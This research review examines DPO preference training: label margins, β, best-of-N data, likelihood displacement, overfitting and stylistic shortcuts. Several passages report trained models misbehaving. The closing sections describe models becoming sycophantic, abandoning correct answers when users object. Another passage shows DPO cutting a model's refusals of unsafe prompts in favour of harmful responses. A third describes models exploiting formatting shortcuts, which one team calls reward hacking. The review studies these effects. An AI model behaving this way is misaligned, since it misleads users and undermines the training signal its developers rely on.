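The label is less misleading when the gap is wide. If the judge's scores are treated as rewards, the correct margins for the rice and invitation pairs from the opening section are 6 and 1. The table compares how strongly DPO pushes the margin up, before scaling by β, with how strongly it would push if the label reflected the true preference rate. A negative number means that training should lower the margin.

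| Implicit margin | DPO, either pair | Correct force, rice | Correct force, invitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.498 | 0.231 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.266 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.047 | 0.045 | −0.222 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0 | −0.266 |

On the rice pair, the recorded label is almost exactly right until the margin reaches 6, when the pair has little effect on training. On the invitation pair, DPO starts by pushing twice as hard as it should. At a margin of 1, where it should stop, it still pushes more than half as hard as it did at the start. Overconfidence in the labels therefore matters mostly for near-ties.

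Wide gaps carry a different risk, because fitting even a perfect label can move the model far from its reference. With β = 0.1, the rice pair's margin of 6 requires the log-probabilities of the two responses to move apart by 60, compared with 10 for the invitation pair.

Some evidence suggests that this matters in practice. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ξ-DPO*, reproduce win rates from an earlier method, β-DPO, whose developers varied β on data with narrow and wide gaps:

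| Data | β = 0.1 | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow gaps | 43 | 37 | 33 |
| Wide gaps | 7 | 28 | 31 |

A weak penalty (a small β) worked well for the model trained on narrow gaps but nearly ruined the one trained on wide gaps. This would be expected if clear-cut pairs pull a model further from its reference. Fan and colleagues offer another explanation, that a larger β removes the influence of pairs the model already separates well and strengthens the correction of pairs it orders wrongly. The two explanations are compatible, and both imply that a developer who switches to wider gaps should not keep the old β.

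Fan and colleagues also varied the margin that SimPO, a relative of DPO that uses no reference model, requires between the two responses. On narrow-gap data, raising the margin from 1 to 6 cut the win rate from 49.5% to 3.2%, while on wide-gap data the win rate rose slightly, from 30.2% to 31.5%. But the team used β = 2 for the narrow gaps and β = 10 for the wide ones, and SimPO multiplies the difference in log-probability by β before comparing it with the required margin. A margin of 6 therefore required a difference of 3 per token on the narrow gaps and only 0.6 on the wide ones, so the results don't prove that a large margin harms only near-ties.

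Removing near-ties should help if they are the main source of overfitting. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested such filtering with Gemma 7B in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, with mixed results. On a dataset of Reddit answers scored by user votes, keeping only pairs with a score difference above 5 raised the MT-Bench score from 6.49 to 7.08. On UltraFeedback, keeping only pairs with a gap above 2 lowered it from 7.40 to 7.07, though this left just 35% of the data. The benefit of filtering seems to depend on how noisy the labels are.

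The UltraFeedback test also suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point on MT-Bench may be little more than chance. Removing only the exact ties, 6% of the data, lowered the score by 0.47 points, more than any stricter filter did. Tied pairs have arbitrary labels, so it is hard to see how removing them could do real damage.

### Best against worst

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, worked out what reward the data implies if developers pair the best of $N$ responses with the worst and the judge never makes a mistake. Whenever the same two responses are paired, the same one wins. A reward model with unlimited flexibility can therefore always lower its loss by widening the margin between them, so no finite margin is optimal. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues found the same for preferences that are certain.

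The calculation becomes tractable if the rejected response is the worst of a separate batch. The reward that fits the data best is then the logarithm of how often a response is chosen divided by how often it is rejected. Let $F$ be the share of responses that a given response beats. When scores vary continuously, so that ties don't occur, the result simplifies to

$$r(x,y) = (N-1)\,\ln\frac{F}{1-F} + \text{constant}.$$

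The ranking is correct, but the size of the reward depends on $N$. For a response at the 90th percentile and another at the median, the implied reward difference is 2.2 with two candidates, 6.6 with four and 64 with 30. These correspond to preference rates of 90%, 99.9% and practically 100%, although the two responses are the same in every case. Pukdee and colleagues prove that for the ordinary method, which takes both responses from one batch, the best reward function of limited size approaches this one exponentially fast as $N$ grows.

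The paper studies reward models, but DPO minimises the same loss with the implicit reward in place of a reward model's score. Substituting the formula into the optimum for DPO gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\left(\frac{F}{1-F}\right)^{(N-1)/\beta}.$$

Raising the number of candidates from 5 to 30 therefore has the same effect on the optimum as dividing β by about seven. This could partly explain why Xiao's team, in the previous section, got worse models when it paired the best and worst of 400 samples instead of 20 without changing the method. It also fits the β-DPO result that wide gaps needed a larger β.

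A second drawback of increasing the number of candidates, $N$, is that the dataset ends up comparing only the very best responses with the very worst, which gives the reward model little information about the range in between. If one outcome is the best and another is the worst, every pair eventually compares those two. Pukdee and colleagues show that the implied margins grow roughly in proportion to $N$, which makes the ranking easier to learn from few pairs, but a measure of how well the comparisons cover the test cases can shrink exponentially.

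Their experiments partly confirm this trade-off. On synthetic data, where the rejected response was chosen at random, reward models trained on few pairs did better with more candidates. From 8,192 pairs upwards, two candidates did at least as well as more, and with 131,072 pairs, two candidates beat eight by up to 10 percentage points. On UltraFeedback prompts, with Llama 3.1 8B writing the responses and a strong reward model used as the ground truth, 2,048 pairs drawn from 16 candidates each gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs drawn from two, though the two-candidate dataset required half as many responses. On this real data, smaller sets of candidates caught up with larger ones but never overtook them, so the loss of coverage may matter less in practice than in theory.

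The implied margin between two responses also depends on the pool of responses, because it grows with the share of the pool that lies between them. Pukdee and colleagues therefore advise developers to add responses in the range where the model most needs to make distinctions. For safety, these are mediocre responses that fall between the harmful and the acceptable ones. Adding more low-scoring responses to a safety dataset raised accuracy, while adding more high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

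### How the chosen response can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the difference between two logarithms. In the opening section's worked example, the logarithm for the chosen invitation rose to 5 and the one for the rejected invitation fell to −15, which gave a margin of 2 at β = 0.1. Values of −10 and −30 give the same margin and the same loss, but they make the model about 22,000 times less likely to write the chosen invitation than it was before training. The lost probability must go to other responses, which nobody has judged.

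*Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2025) explains why the probabilities of both responses in a pair tend to drift downwards. After SFT, both are far more probable than random text, so arbitrary changes to the model are more likely to lower their probabilities than to raise them. Once the margin is large, the gradient is close to zero and too small to bring the chosen response's probability back up.

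Preference training often lowers the probability of the preferred responses. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) calls this likelihood displacement and cites at least six earlier papers that report it, including one by Rafailov and others (2024). It can produce the opposite of the intended behaviour. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe prompts, its refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful responses.

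Clear-cut pairs should be less prone to displacement. Razin et al. theorize that displacement comes from pairs whose two responses have similar internal representations in the model, so that lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. Removing those pairs largely prevented the harm in their experiments. Kim et al. found that the two responses in an UltraFeedback pair tend to be less similar when GPT-4's scores are further apart, although with a lot of variation. They measured similarity with a separate sentence model, so this is only indirect support. Geng et al. found that the probabilities of both responses fell when the pairs came from two strong models of the same family, which is also consistent with the theory.

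A wide gap isn't complete protection, however, because the loss doesn't determine the responses' absolute probabilities. One remedy is to add a term that rewards the model for keeping the chosen response likely, as SFT does. *GroupDPO* (2026) tests this on Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter SFT model, using a DPO variant that works with groups of eight responses. With β = 2 and no such term, the model's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, fell from 74.2% at checkpoint 200 (presumably training steps) to 0.0% at the last checkpoint, 1,139, where it also scored zero on AIME and on logic puzzles. With the extra term and the same β, it finished at 85.8% on MATH-500.

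Guo and colleagues propose a different remedy. They show that the DPO loss can be split into a part that favours preferred responses and a part that holds the model near its reference. Ordinary DPO calculates the second part only from the two responses in each pair, so it can't detect when the probabilities of both fall together. Their method, PRO, also includes all other possible responses, grouped as a single item. That item's probability is almost 1 before and after training, so the other two can be measured against it.

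Training on UltraFeedback, with the best β for each method, raised Mistral 7B's IFEval score from 2.4% to 29.0% with PRO and to 19.2% with DPO. PRO also scored 1.9 points higher than DPO on AlpacaEval 2, but made almost no difference on ARC, a test of school science. The IFEval gain is notable because programs check the answers.

### When does further training start to hurt?

The best evidence on clear-cut pairs comes from Olmo 3, for which Ettinger and colleagues trained models on different numbers of their size-heuristic pairs from the two Qwen3 models. Scores on AlpacaEval and on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, rose up to about 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, after which more data made no difference or lowered them. AIME 2024 scores were still improving when the other two began to drop. Early experiments with judged pairs showed similar trends.

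The problem seems to be the total amount of training. The larger datasets contain more distinct pairs, so the model isn't simply memorising a small set of examples, as it would in textbook overfitting. The total amount of training was also the problem in Geng and colleagues' logistic regression example, where the student improved at first and then kept going in the wrong directions. The decline also begins at different points on different benchmarks, so no single stopping point is best for every use of a model.

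*GroupDPO* reports newer curves for the same model family, this time trained with the extra likelihood term. Each cell shows the scores at an earlier checkpoint and the last one.

| β | Earlier checkpoint | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | ZebraLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 29.8 → 23.5 | 87.4 → 85.8 | 18.8 → 24.4 |
| 5 | 600 | 33.3 → 24.2 | 87.2 → 85.8 | 21.9 → 24.8 |
| 10 | 600 | 33.3 → 29.4 | 87.4 → 86.6 | 21.9 → 26.6 |
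| 15 | 1,100 | 29.6 → 26.5 | 86.6 → 87.2 | 26.4 → 27.4 |

Here ZebraLogic kept improving while AIME fell, the reverse of the Olmo 3 curves, so those curves don't show that mathematics always tolerates more preference training than logic puzzles do. A larger β mostly reduced the drop in AIME scores, as the theory would suggest. The smaller changes may be noise, since AIME fell by 3.1 points over only 39 steps in the last row. The earlier checkpoints also differ from row to row, presumably because each was chosen because it scored best, which would exaggerate the later declines.

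Two other groups used a judge's scores to measure the decline. When Kim and colleagues ran DPO on UltraFeedback, the implicit margin on held-out pairs grew gradually for two epochs (passes through the data), then jumped in the third as the MT-Bench score dropped. Guo and colleagues trained a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model on human-labelled conversations. Its responses grew sharply longer during DPO, while its win rate fell substantially.

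#### Overfitting without visible harm

*The Paradox of Preference* (Devanathan, Nathan and Kumar, 2024) reports that Zephyr's developers saw signs of overfitting in the first epoch of DPO, but that further epochs still improved the model's performance. A falling training loss therefore does not by itself show that a model is getting worse.

Devanathan and colleagues found much the same when they trained Zephyr's SFT model on pairs labelled by GPT-4 Turbo. By the end, the training loss had fallen to 0.018, which corresponds to a margin of about 4 if every pair had the same margin. The MT-Bench score had risen from 6.75 before DPO to 6.99, its highest value in the run. With human labels, the loss fell to 0.031 and the score ended at 6.72, no better than before DPO.

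The absence of a drop is weak evidence against overfitting, because even training on mostly reversed preferences didn't noticeably lower the MT-Bench score in the same experiment. When the team swapped the chosen and rejected responses in half of the GPT-4 Turbo pairs, which leaves the labels with no information, the score was 7.08. With three-quarters of the pairs swapped, it was 6.98.

The size of the margin is also a poor guide to overfitting when β changes. With human labels, reducing β from 0.1 to 0.00625 raised the final training loss to 0.219 and the MT-Bench score to 7.18. The team describes this as less overfitting, and the model did fit the labels less closely. But it also moved further from the reference model. By the same rough conversion, the log-probabilities of the two responses moved apart by about 225, compared with 35 at the original β.

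### Stopping early, softening labels and capping margins

The simplest remedy is to stop training sooner. Ettinger and colleagues tune the number of pairs together with the learning rate and choose the combination that performs best on their development tests. In the table from *GroupDPO*, the earlier checkpoint scores between 3 and 9 points higher on AIME than the later one, but between 1 and 6 points lower on ZebraLogic. Early stopping limits the total amount of training but can't set a separate limit for each pair.

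#### Soft labels

Kim and colleagues use the judge's scores to set a separate target for each pair. If the judged gap is $m$, they replace the label "chosen" with a probability $\sigma(\gamma m)$ that the chosen response would win, where the constant $\gamma$ sets how much each point on the judge's scale counts. The loss is then lowest when the implicit margin equals $\gamma m$, which is finite and proportional to the gap. In their illustration, a gap of 9 gives 95% and a gap of 3 about 70%, so $\gamma$ is roughly 0.33. The target margin would be 2.0 for the rice pair and 0.33 for the invitation pair.

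The gains from soft labels depended on the data. On UltraFeedback, soft labels raised Gemma 7B's MT-Bench score from 7.40 to 7.53 and Llama 3 8B's from 7.41 to 7.58, differences small enough to be due to chance. On the Reddit data, ordinary DPO lowered Gemma's score from 6.84 to 6.49, while soft labels raised it to 7.23. The model's confidence also matched its accuracy better, with the average gap between them falling from 0.20 to 0.10 on a set of older preference datasets.

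The size of the gap seems to matter, because softening every label equally didn't help. Reducing all targets by the same amount gave 7.12 on UltraFeedback, below ordinary DPO. In Devanathan and colleagues' tests, uniform softening also did worse than DPO at every level of label noise they introduced, even though it is mainly meant to protect against noise.

#### A finite target for every pair

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed a more drastic change, called identity preference optimization (IPO). It replaces the sigmoid with a squared distance from a fixed target:

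$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2.$$

Multiplying IPO's target by β gives an implicit margin of 0.5 for every pair, whether the judge's scores were 9 against 3 or 9 against 8. In an example with only two possible responses, equally likely at first, and one that always wins, IPO gives the winner a final probability of 62% when β = 1 and 99.3% when β = 0.1. The penalty therefore works as intended again under IPO, whereas DPO drives the probability to 100% in both cases.

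The published evidence for IPO consisted of toy problems like this one. On language models, it has mostly done worse than DPO:

| Experiment | Test | DPO | IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, Gemma 7B | MT-Bench | 7.40 | 6.50 |
| Devanathan and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo labels | MT-Bench | 6.99 | 5.13 |
| The same, human labels, tuned β | MT-Bench | 7.18 | 7.11 |
| Fan and colleagues, Llama 3 8B | AlpacaEval 2 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
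| The same, stronger reward model | AlpacaEval 2 | 51.9 | 40.6 |
| The same team, Mistral 7B | AlpacaEval 2 | 20.3 | 22.3 |
| The same team, Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval 2 | 70.4 | 62.6 |

Part of the problem may be the choice of β. At β = 0.1, IPO's target is a difference of 5 between the two logarithms, while a DPO margin of 4 means a difference of 40. So the same β constrains IPO much more tightly, and tuning β closed nearly all of the gap in Devanathan and colleagues' experiment. These tests all measure a judge's opinion, but IPO didn't preserve other abilities either. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* reports that both DPO and IPO significantly lowered scores on GSM8K, MATH and a test of common sense after training on human preferences unrelated to those tasks.

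#### Caps that don't pull back

IPO's squared loss also penalises margins that are too large, so it pushes the responses in well-separated pairs back together. Fan and colleagues tested whether this is harmful. Their method, ξ-DPO, sets a target for the relative difference between the two responses' average log-probabilities per token. Once a pair exceeds the target, its gradient drops almost to zero, so the model keeps the separation it has.

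On Llama 3 8B, this version reached a length-controlled win rate of 57.5% on AlpacaEval 2. When the loss also shrank margins above the target, the win rate fell to 21.7%, below the 24.0% the model had scored before preference training. Setting the gradient to zero beyond the target gave 57.2%. So a capped margin can work well, provided the loss stops widening margins at the target without shrinking larger ones. Shrinking large margins may also explain IPO's poor record, although the two losses differ in other ways.

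ξ-DPO scored 1.9 to 3.3 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than SimPO, which has no cap, across four combinations of model and data. On MT-Bench, the team reports SimPO scores for only three of the four, and ξ-DPO scored at most 0.2 points higher on those. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the cap, because ξ-DPO also measures the margin differently.

Fan and colleagues set the cap from the margins that the model assigns before training. They use the 95th percentile for data they class as narrow-gap and the 99.9th for wide-gap data, because a low cap would stop training on clear-cut pairs too early. They infer the class from the reward model used to build the dataset, assuming that a weaker reward model can only distinguish responses that clearly differ in quality. This is a rough proxy, because the gap also depends on which responses were available.

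Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, train several models on separate parts of the dataset, without adjusting individual margins. They combine the models pessimistically, favouring responses on which all of them agree. A preference that one model has exaggerated from a few pairs therefore has little effect unless the others learned it too. In a simplified setting, they prove that this method needs data covering only one good model's responses, whereas the guarantees for DPO require data covering the responses of every model that training might produce.

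## What do the pairs teach besides quality?

A preference label records which response won but not why, so a model can learn from any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected responses. Geng and colleagues isolated one such difference in the toy experiment from the opening section. They used DPO to train a model on pairs in which the chosen response had three bold headings and the rejected one had two, and the model's average rose from 5.9 headings per response to 81.1.

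The team made the number of bold sections almost the only systematic difference between the responses in each pair. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model they later trained, wrote all the responses. The team told it exactly how many bold sections to include and checked the count with a program, but the training prompts asked for bold sections without giving a number. In one published example, the count rose from 5 to 89.

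The overshoot to 81 headings comes from how a neural network generalises, not from any preference for 81 headings in the data. Every pair compared three headings with two, and the DPO loss depends only on the probabilities of responses in the dataset. The simplest change that makes a three-heading response more likely than a two-heading one is probably a stronger tendency to start another heading, and that tendency continues after the third.

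Developers rely on the same effect when the chosen responses are better than the rejected ones. If the chosen solutions include a check of the working slightly more often than the rejected ones, the trained model may include one more often than either set does. But DPO can't distinguish a useful habit from a useless one when both are more common in the chosen responses.

The 81.1 figure is probably closer to the worst case than to a typical result. Geng and colleagues tried several training settings and kept the one that did best on held-out prompts, presumably the one that produced the most headings. A few runaway responses can also inflate an average. Even SFT on responses with nine headings produced an average of 24.6, although imitation doesn't train a model to write more than nine.

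Ordinary preference data produces a similar overshoot in length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that models trained with DPO on human-labelled conversations and Reddit summaries wrote responses that were longer on average than both the chosen and the rejected ones. Responses were longer at smaller values of β.

### How much can one feature give away?

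Curci and colleagues calculated how well a feature predicts the label when one model writes every chosen response and another writes every rejected one. Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as a bulleted list, and suppose the two models use it in shares $p_c$ and $p_r$ of their responses. Someone who sees only this feature can guess that the response with the list won, and toss a coin when both or neither have one. If the models write independently, the guess is right with probability

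$$p_c(1-p_r) + \tfrac12\big[p_c\,p_r + (1-p_c)(1-p_r)\big] = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12(p_c - p_r).$$

The first term covers pairs in which only the chosen response has a list, and the bracket covers ties. If the rejected model uses lists more often, the best guess is the response without a list, so the accuracy in either case is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12|p_c - p_r|$.

Suppose the chosen model uses lists in 90% of its responses and the rejected model in 20%. Only the chosen response has a list in 72% of pairs, only the rejected one has a list in 2%, and the other 26% are ties. Someone who always guesses that the response with a list was chosen, and guesses at random on ties, would be right in 72% plus half of 26%, or 85% of pairs.

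The formula holds even when the two models' choices are correlated, as they will be because some prompts call for lists. Whatever the correlation, the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has a list exceeds the share in which only the rejected one does by $p_c - p_r$, which is enough to give the same result.

Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't weaken the shortcut, and an average over the whole dataset can hide it. Suppose the chosen model uses lists in 80% of mathematics responses and 20% of casual ones, while the rejected model does the opposite. If the dataset has equal numbers of each, lists predict the label no better than chance overall. Within each subject, however, they predict it 80% of the time, with a list indicating the chosen response in mathematics and the rejected one in casual conversation. A language model can easily identify a prompt's subject,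 so it can still learn the shortcut.

The size heuristic especially encourages such shortcuts because its labels depend only on which model wrote each response. A model can match every label by learning to recognise the larger model's writing. If it instead learned to judge quality as GPT-4o does, it would match the labels on only about 80% of Geng and colleagues' pairs, because GPT-4o's judgments differ from the labels on the rest. The loss therefore favours recognising the author over judging the response.

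Using a judge to label responses from a pool of models weakens the shortcut, because the same model sometimes wins and sometimes loses. If the model that uses more lists wrote the chosen response in 70% of pairs and the rejected one in 30%, the average difference in list use would shrink from 0.7 to 0.28, and the guesser's accuracy would fall from 85% to 64%. Accuracy falls to 50% only if list use is unrelated to winning. If stronger models tend to write longer responses, length will still help predict the winner, even with a very large pool.

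### Length and formatting in real pairs

To measure these effects, Curci and colleagues took the preference dataset for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which was built using a pool of models and a judge. They kept the prompts but replaced the responses with ones from five pairs of models, always marking the larger model's response as chosen. The last column shows how much each dataset changed OLMo-2-1B-SFT's average score on four benchmarks.

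| Source of responses | Chosen response longer | Median difference (characters) | Change after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool and judge | 55% | 64 | +4.80 |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% | 510 | +0.46 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% | 524 | +0.67 |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% | 723 | −0.53 |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% | 0 | −0.88 |
| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% | −8 | −0.44 |

The single pairs lowered the score by 0.14 points on average, while the pooled and judged data raised it by 4.8. None of the four benchmarks depends on a judge's opinion, so the gain from the pooled data didn't come from matching a benchmark judge's taste.

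Length can't explain the whole difference, because the two OLMo 2 pairs had almost no length bias yet did worse than the Qwen3 pairs. Curci and colleagues therefore looked at formatting in responses to GSM8K problems. They recorded 11 features, such as bold text, numbered lists and a box around the final answer, and trained a simple classifier on them to tell chosen from rejected responses without using their length. The classifier ranked a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time on one of the OLMo 2 pairs, and 100% of the time on another pair, which the team picked to show how extreme the problem can be.

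The task may require some of these features, such as a marker before the final answer. The team replies that both models should then use the marker, so it wouldn't distinguish their responses. But if only one model follows the required format, the marker reflects a real difference in quality and also helps identify which model wrote the response.

Models also learned to order the single-pair data about 27% more accurately than the judged data, without matching gains on benchmarks. Curci and colleagues call this reward hacking, arguing that the prompts and the underlying difference in quality were the same in both cases. But the responses came from different models, so the quality gaps may have differed. Judged data also contains near-ties and mislabelled pairs, which are hard for any model to order.

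#### The same responses with different labels

*DCRM* (Huang and Goyal, 2025) reports a cleaner comparison that kept the responses fixed. Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B each answered 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. In one dataset, a reward model picked the better response, which was Gemma's about 70% of the time. In the other, Gemma's response was always the chosen one. The table shows the results for Llama 2 7B Chat, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on the two preference benchmarks.

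| Training data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.6 | 8.9 | 23.3 |
| Reward model picks the winner | 14.1 | 10.6 | 22.2 |
| Gemma always wins | 13.3 | 6.7 | 18.6 |

After training on pairs that always labelled Gemma's response the winner, the model used many more emojis, bold markers and bullet points. These were more common in Gemma's responses than in Mistral's, so the model had clearly picked up Gemma's style. Llama 3.2 1B also did worse on AlpacaEval 2 with the fixed labels, by 2.2 or 9.7 points, because the paper gives two different scores for that model.

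This comparison doesn't prove that style caused the lower scores. Always preferring Gemma also gives about 30% of the pairs the opposite label from the reward model's, and wrong labels can lower scores by themselves.

A second case avoids that problem, because the chosen responses were human-written solutions to GSM8K problems and the rejected ones were Llama 2 7B Chat's own attempts. These labels are more reliable than those in most preference datasets, but DPO still lowered the model's GSM8K accuracy from 23.9% to 18.2%. Its responses filled up with repeated, meaningless calculations and used many more digits, which were also much more common in the human solutions. This matches what He and colleagues saw when they always rejected the trained model's own responses.

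### Why does the size heuristic sometimes work?

These failures are hard to reconcile with the size heuristic's successes. Geng and colleagues matched the results of the OLMo 2 preference data when they trained the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model on single-pair data, but Curci and colleagues fell far short of them with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Both teams divided each response's log-probability by the response's length, so the loss function doesn't explain the difference.

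The pairs may also teach a model to prefer longer or shorter responses. In Geng and colleagues' best dataset, the chosen responses averaged 709 tokens and the rejected ones 777. They suspect that the small models sometimes repeated themselves until they hit the length limit. A model could still learn to favour length from this data, because a few very long rejected responses could outweigh many pairs in which the chosen response was slightly longer. Curci and colleagues discarded responses that hit the limit, which removed a distraction but perhaps also useful examples of what to avoid.

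The trained models also differed. Apart from OLMo-2-1B-SFT, Curci and colleagues trained finished chat models, which may have had less to gain. On the three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, even the judged data raised scores by only 0.5 to 1.8 points.

The rejected responses may have been too good for OLMo-2-1B-SFT. The three pairs that lowered its score used OLMo 2 1B Instruct or Gemma 2 9B for the rejected responses, and both solve far more GSM8K problems than it does. Training may therefore have pushed it away from answers better than its own, as Geng and colleagues suspected happened with their pairs of strong Qwen models. But this can't fully explain the drop, because the same OLMo 2 pairs gave Qwen2 1.5B its largest single-pair gains, although that model is also weaker at GSM8K than OLMo 2 1B Instruct.

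Geng and colleagues reported their best run, while Curci and colleagues averaged results over five pairs. Reporting only the best of those five would not close the gap, because it gained just 0.67 points on OLMo-2-1B-SFT.

Nobody has yet trained the same model on both teams' pairs. Curci and colleagues did not test whether removing the shortcuts would restore scores. They consider removal impractical on a large dataset because the relevant features vary by subject. Since the Olmo 3 team and Melikidze and colleagues also got large gains from the size heuristic, the most likely explanation is that a single pair of generators always creates shortcuts, but that the damage depends on the two generators and the model being trained.

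### A habit that no single pair shows

In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic agreement, which means giving up a correct answer because the user objects to it. Unlike formatting, this habit isn't visible in the data. They asked each model 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study could answer, then raised one of 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again.", and measured how often the model switched to a wrong answer.

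| Version of Olmo 3 7B | Switched to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| After SFT | 12.5% |
| After the full DPO stage | 31.6% |
| After reinforcement learning | 33.0% |
| SFT, then DPO on judged pairs only | 21.1% |
| SFT, then DPO on size-heuristic pairs only | 35% or 38.1% |
| The same pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |

The paper reports 35% for the size-heuristic pairs in its main text and 38.1% in its detailed results. By either figure, these pairs had a larger effect than the judged pairs.

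Reversing the labels is not a usable fix because it teaches the model to prefer the responses of the tiny Qwen3 0.6B. The model's accuracy on the full set of test questions fell from 56.3% to 39.3%, mostly because long-winded replies hit the length limit before giving an answer.

The trained model switched far more often than either model it learned from. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses, switched 13.6% of the time, and Qwen3 0.6B switched 0.6%. As with the bold headings, DPO seems to have extended the difference between the two. To test this, Blank and colleagues regenerated the responses with 15 pairs of models and trained Olmo 3's SFT model on each pair's responses. The table shows seven of the pairs.

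| Chosen model (own rate) | Rejected model (own rate) | Rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 38.1% |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | 36.5% |
| Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | Qwen3 14B (5.3%) | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B (26.3%) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2%) | 21.9% |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | 17.9% |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1%) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4%) | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6%) | Qwen3 32B (13.6%) | 0.6% |

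The chosen model's own switching rate poorly predicts the trained model's rate. Qwen3 14B rarely switched, but training a model to prefer it to one that almost never switched nearly tripled the trained model's rate. OLMo 2 32B switched five times as often as Qwen3 14B, but training a model to prefer it to OLMo 2 7B, which switched even more often, slightly lowered the trained model's rate. Across all the pairs, the log ratio of the two models' rates explained 76% of the variation in the results.

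The ratio isn't the only influence, because training on responses from the two Llama models raised the rate by more than nine points even though their own rates were nearly equal. A wide gap in size or quality may also have an effect, but the experiment can't fully separate that effect from the ratio's because the larger model in a family was often the more compliant one.

The preference data contains almost nothing that looks like sycophantic agreement. Only 4% of the pairs are multi-turn conversations, and only 11 of those include a factual correction by the user. Blank and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 check whether each response endorsed the user's stated view. It found agreement in 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones. By Curci and colleagues' formula, visible agreement would predict the label 50.2% of the time, which is close to chance. A dataset can therefore pass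 a test for visible shortcuts and still teach a model an unwanted habit.

#### Filtering does not remove it

If a small group of pairs caused the problem, developers could delete them. Blank and colleagues tried this with a method that compares each pair's effect on the model's internal activity with the change that DPO produced. Removing 60,000 pairs made no difference, although in earlier research, removing 30,000 pairs with the same method had reduced a different unwanted behaviour by 63%.

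The team also tried to pick out the 25,000 pairs most likely to encourage switching. With Olmo 3's training settings, these pairs had no more effect than 25,000 random ones. Many pairs across the whole dataset each seem to encourage switching slightly.

Training on less data helps only a little. The rate rose to 14.3% with 10,000 random size-heuristic pairs, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000. The model had already acquired most of the habit by the point where some of Olmo 3's benchmark scores peaked.

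Changing the source of the responses worked better. The official Tülu 3 model was trained on judged responses from a pool of models, and its rate of switching fell from 11.4% to 7.0% during DPO. When Blank and colleagues used the two Qwen3 models to answer the same prompts and trained the same starting model on those responses, the rate rose to 27.0%. They recommend choosing generators with similar rates of sycophantic agreement, or letting a judge choose from a large pool.

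SFT on the chosen responses alone produced nearly half of DPO's increase in Olmo 3's rate, bringing it to 21.3%, so the contrast between responses isn't the only cause. Six other preference methods, including SimPO, raised the rate at least as much as DPO did.

How serious the change is depends on what the test measures. Some of the objections are also instructions, so a model that changes its answer after "Try again" may partly be following instructions better. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the SFT model already gave in 97.5% of the time, so DPO had little room to make this worse. Blank and colleagues used only factual multiple-choice questions and trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

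### Making pairs differ only in quality

Ideally, the two responses in a pair would differ only in quality. Developers have tried to get closer to this by limiting differences in length, using more generators, editing one response to produce the other, and selecting pairs that are already similar.

#### Limiting differences in length

In Olmo 3's unfiltered data, a fifth of the judged pairs differed in length by more than 538 tokens, and a fifth of the size-heuristic pairs by more than 564. Ettinger and colleagues capped the difference at 100 tokens for chat and multi-turn pairs, which made the model's responses much shorter but somewhat reduced its performance at the DPO stage. The team accepted the loss because shorter responses were more usable, and reinforcement learning then progressed more reliably from the length-controlled model. A developer who compared datasets only by scores after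 DPO would have rejected the cap.

A cap limits how much the two responses differ in length, but not which one is longer. If the chosen response were always 90 tokens longer, every pair would pass the filter and length would still predict every label. The heading experiment shows that a model can exaggerate even a small difference if it is consistent, so developers should also check how often the longer response is chosen.

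Another approach changes the loss. A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so long responses can influence DPO more than short ones. Dividing by length corrects this but can't remove a length bias already in the labels. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) makes the loss less sensitive to length and reports responses 7.8% to 37.9% shorter than DPO's, with better scores on MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2.

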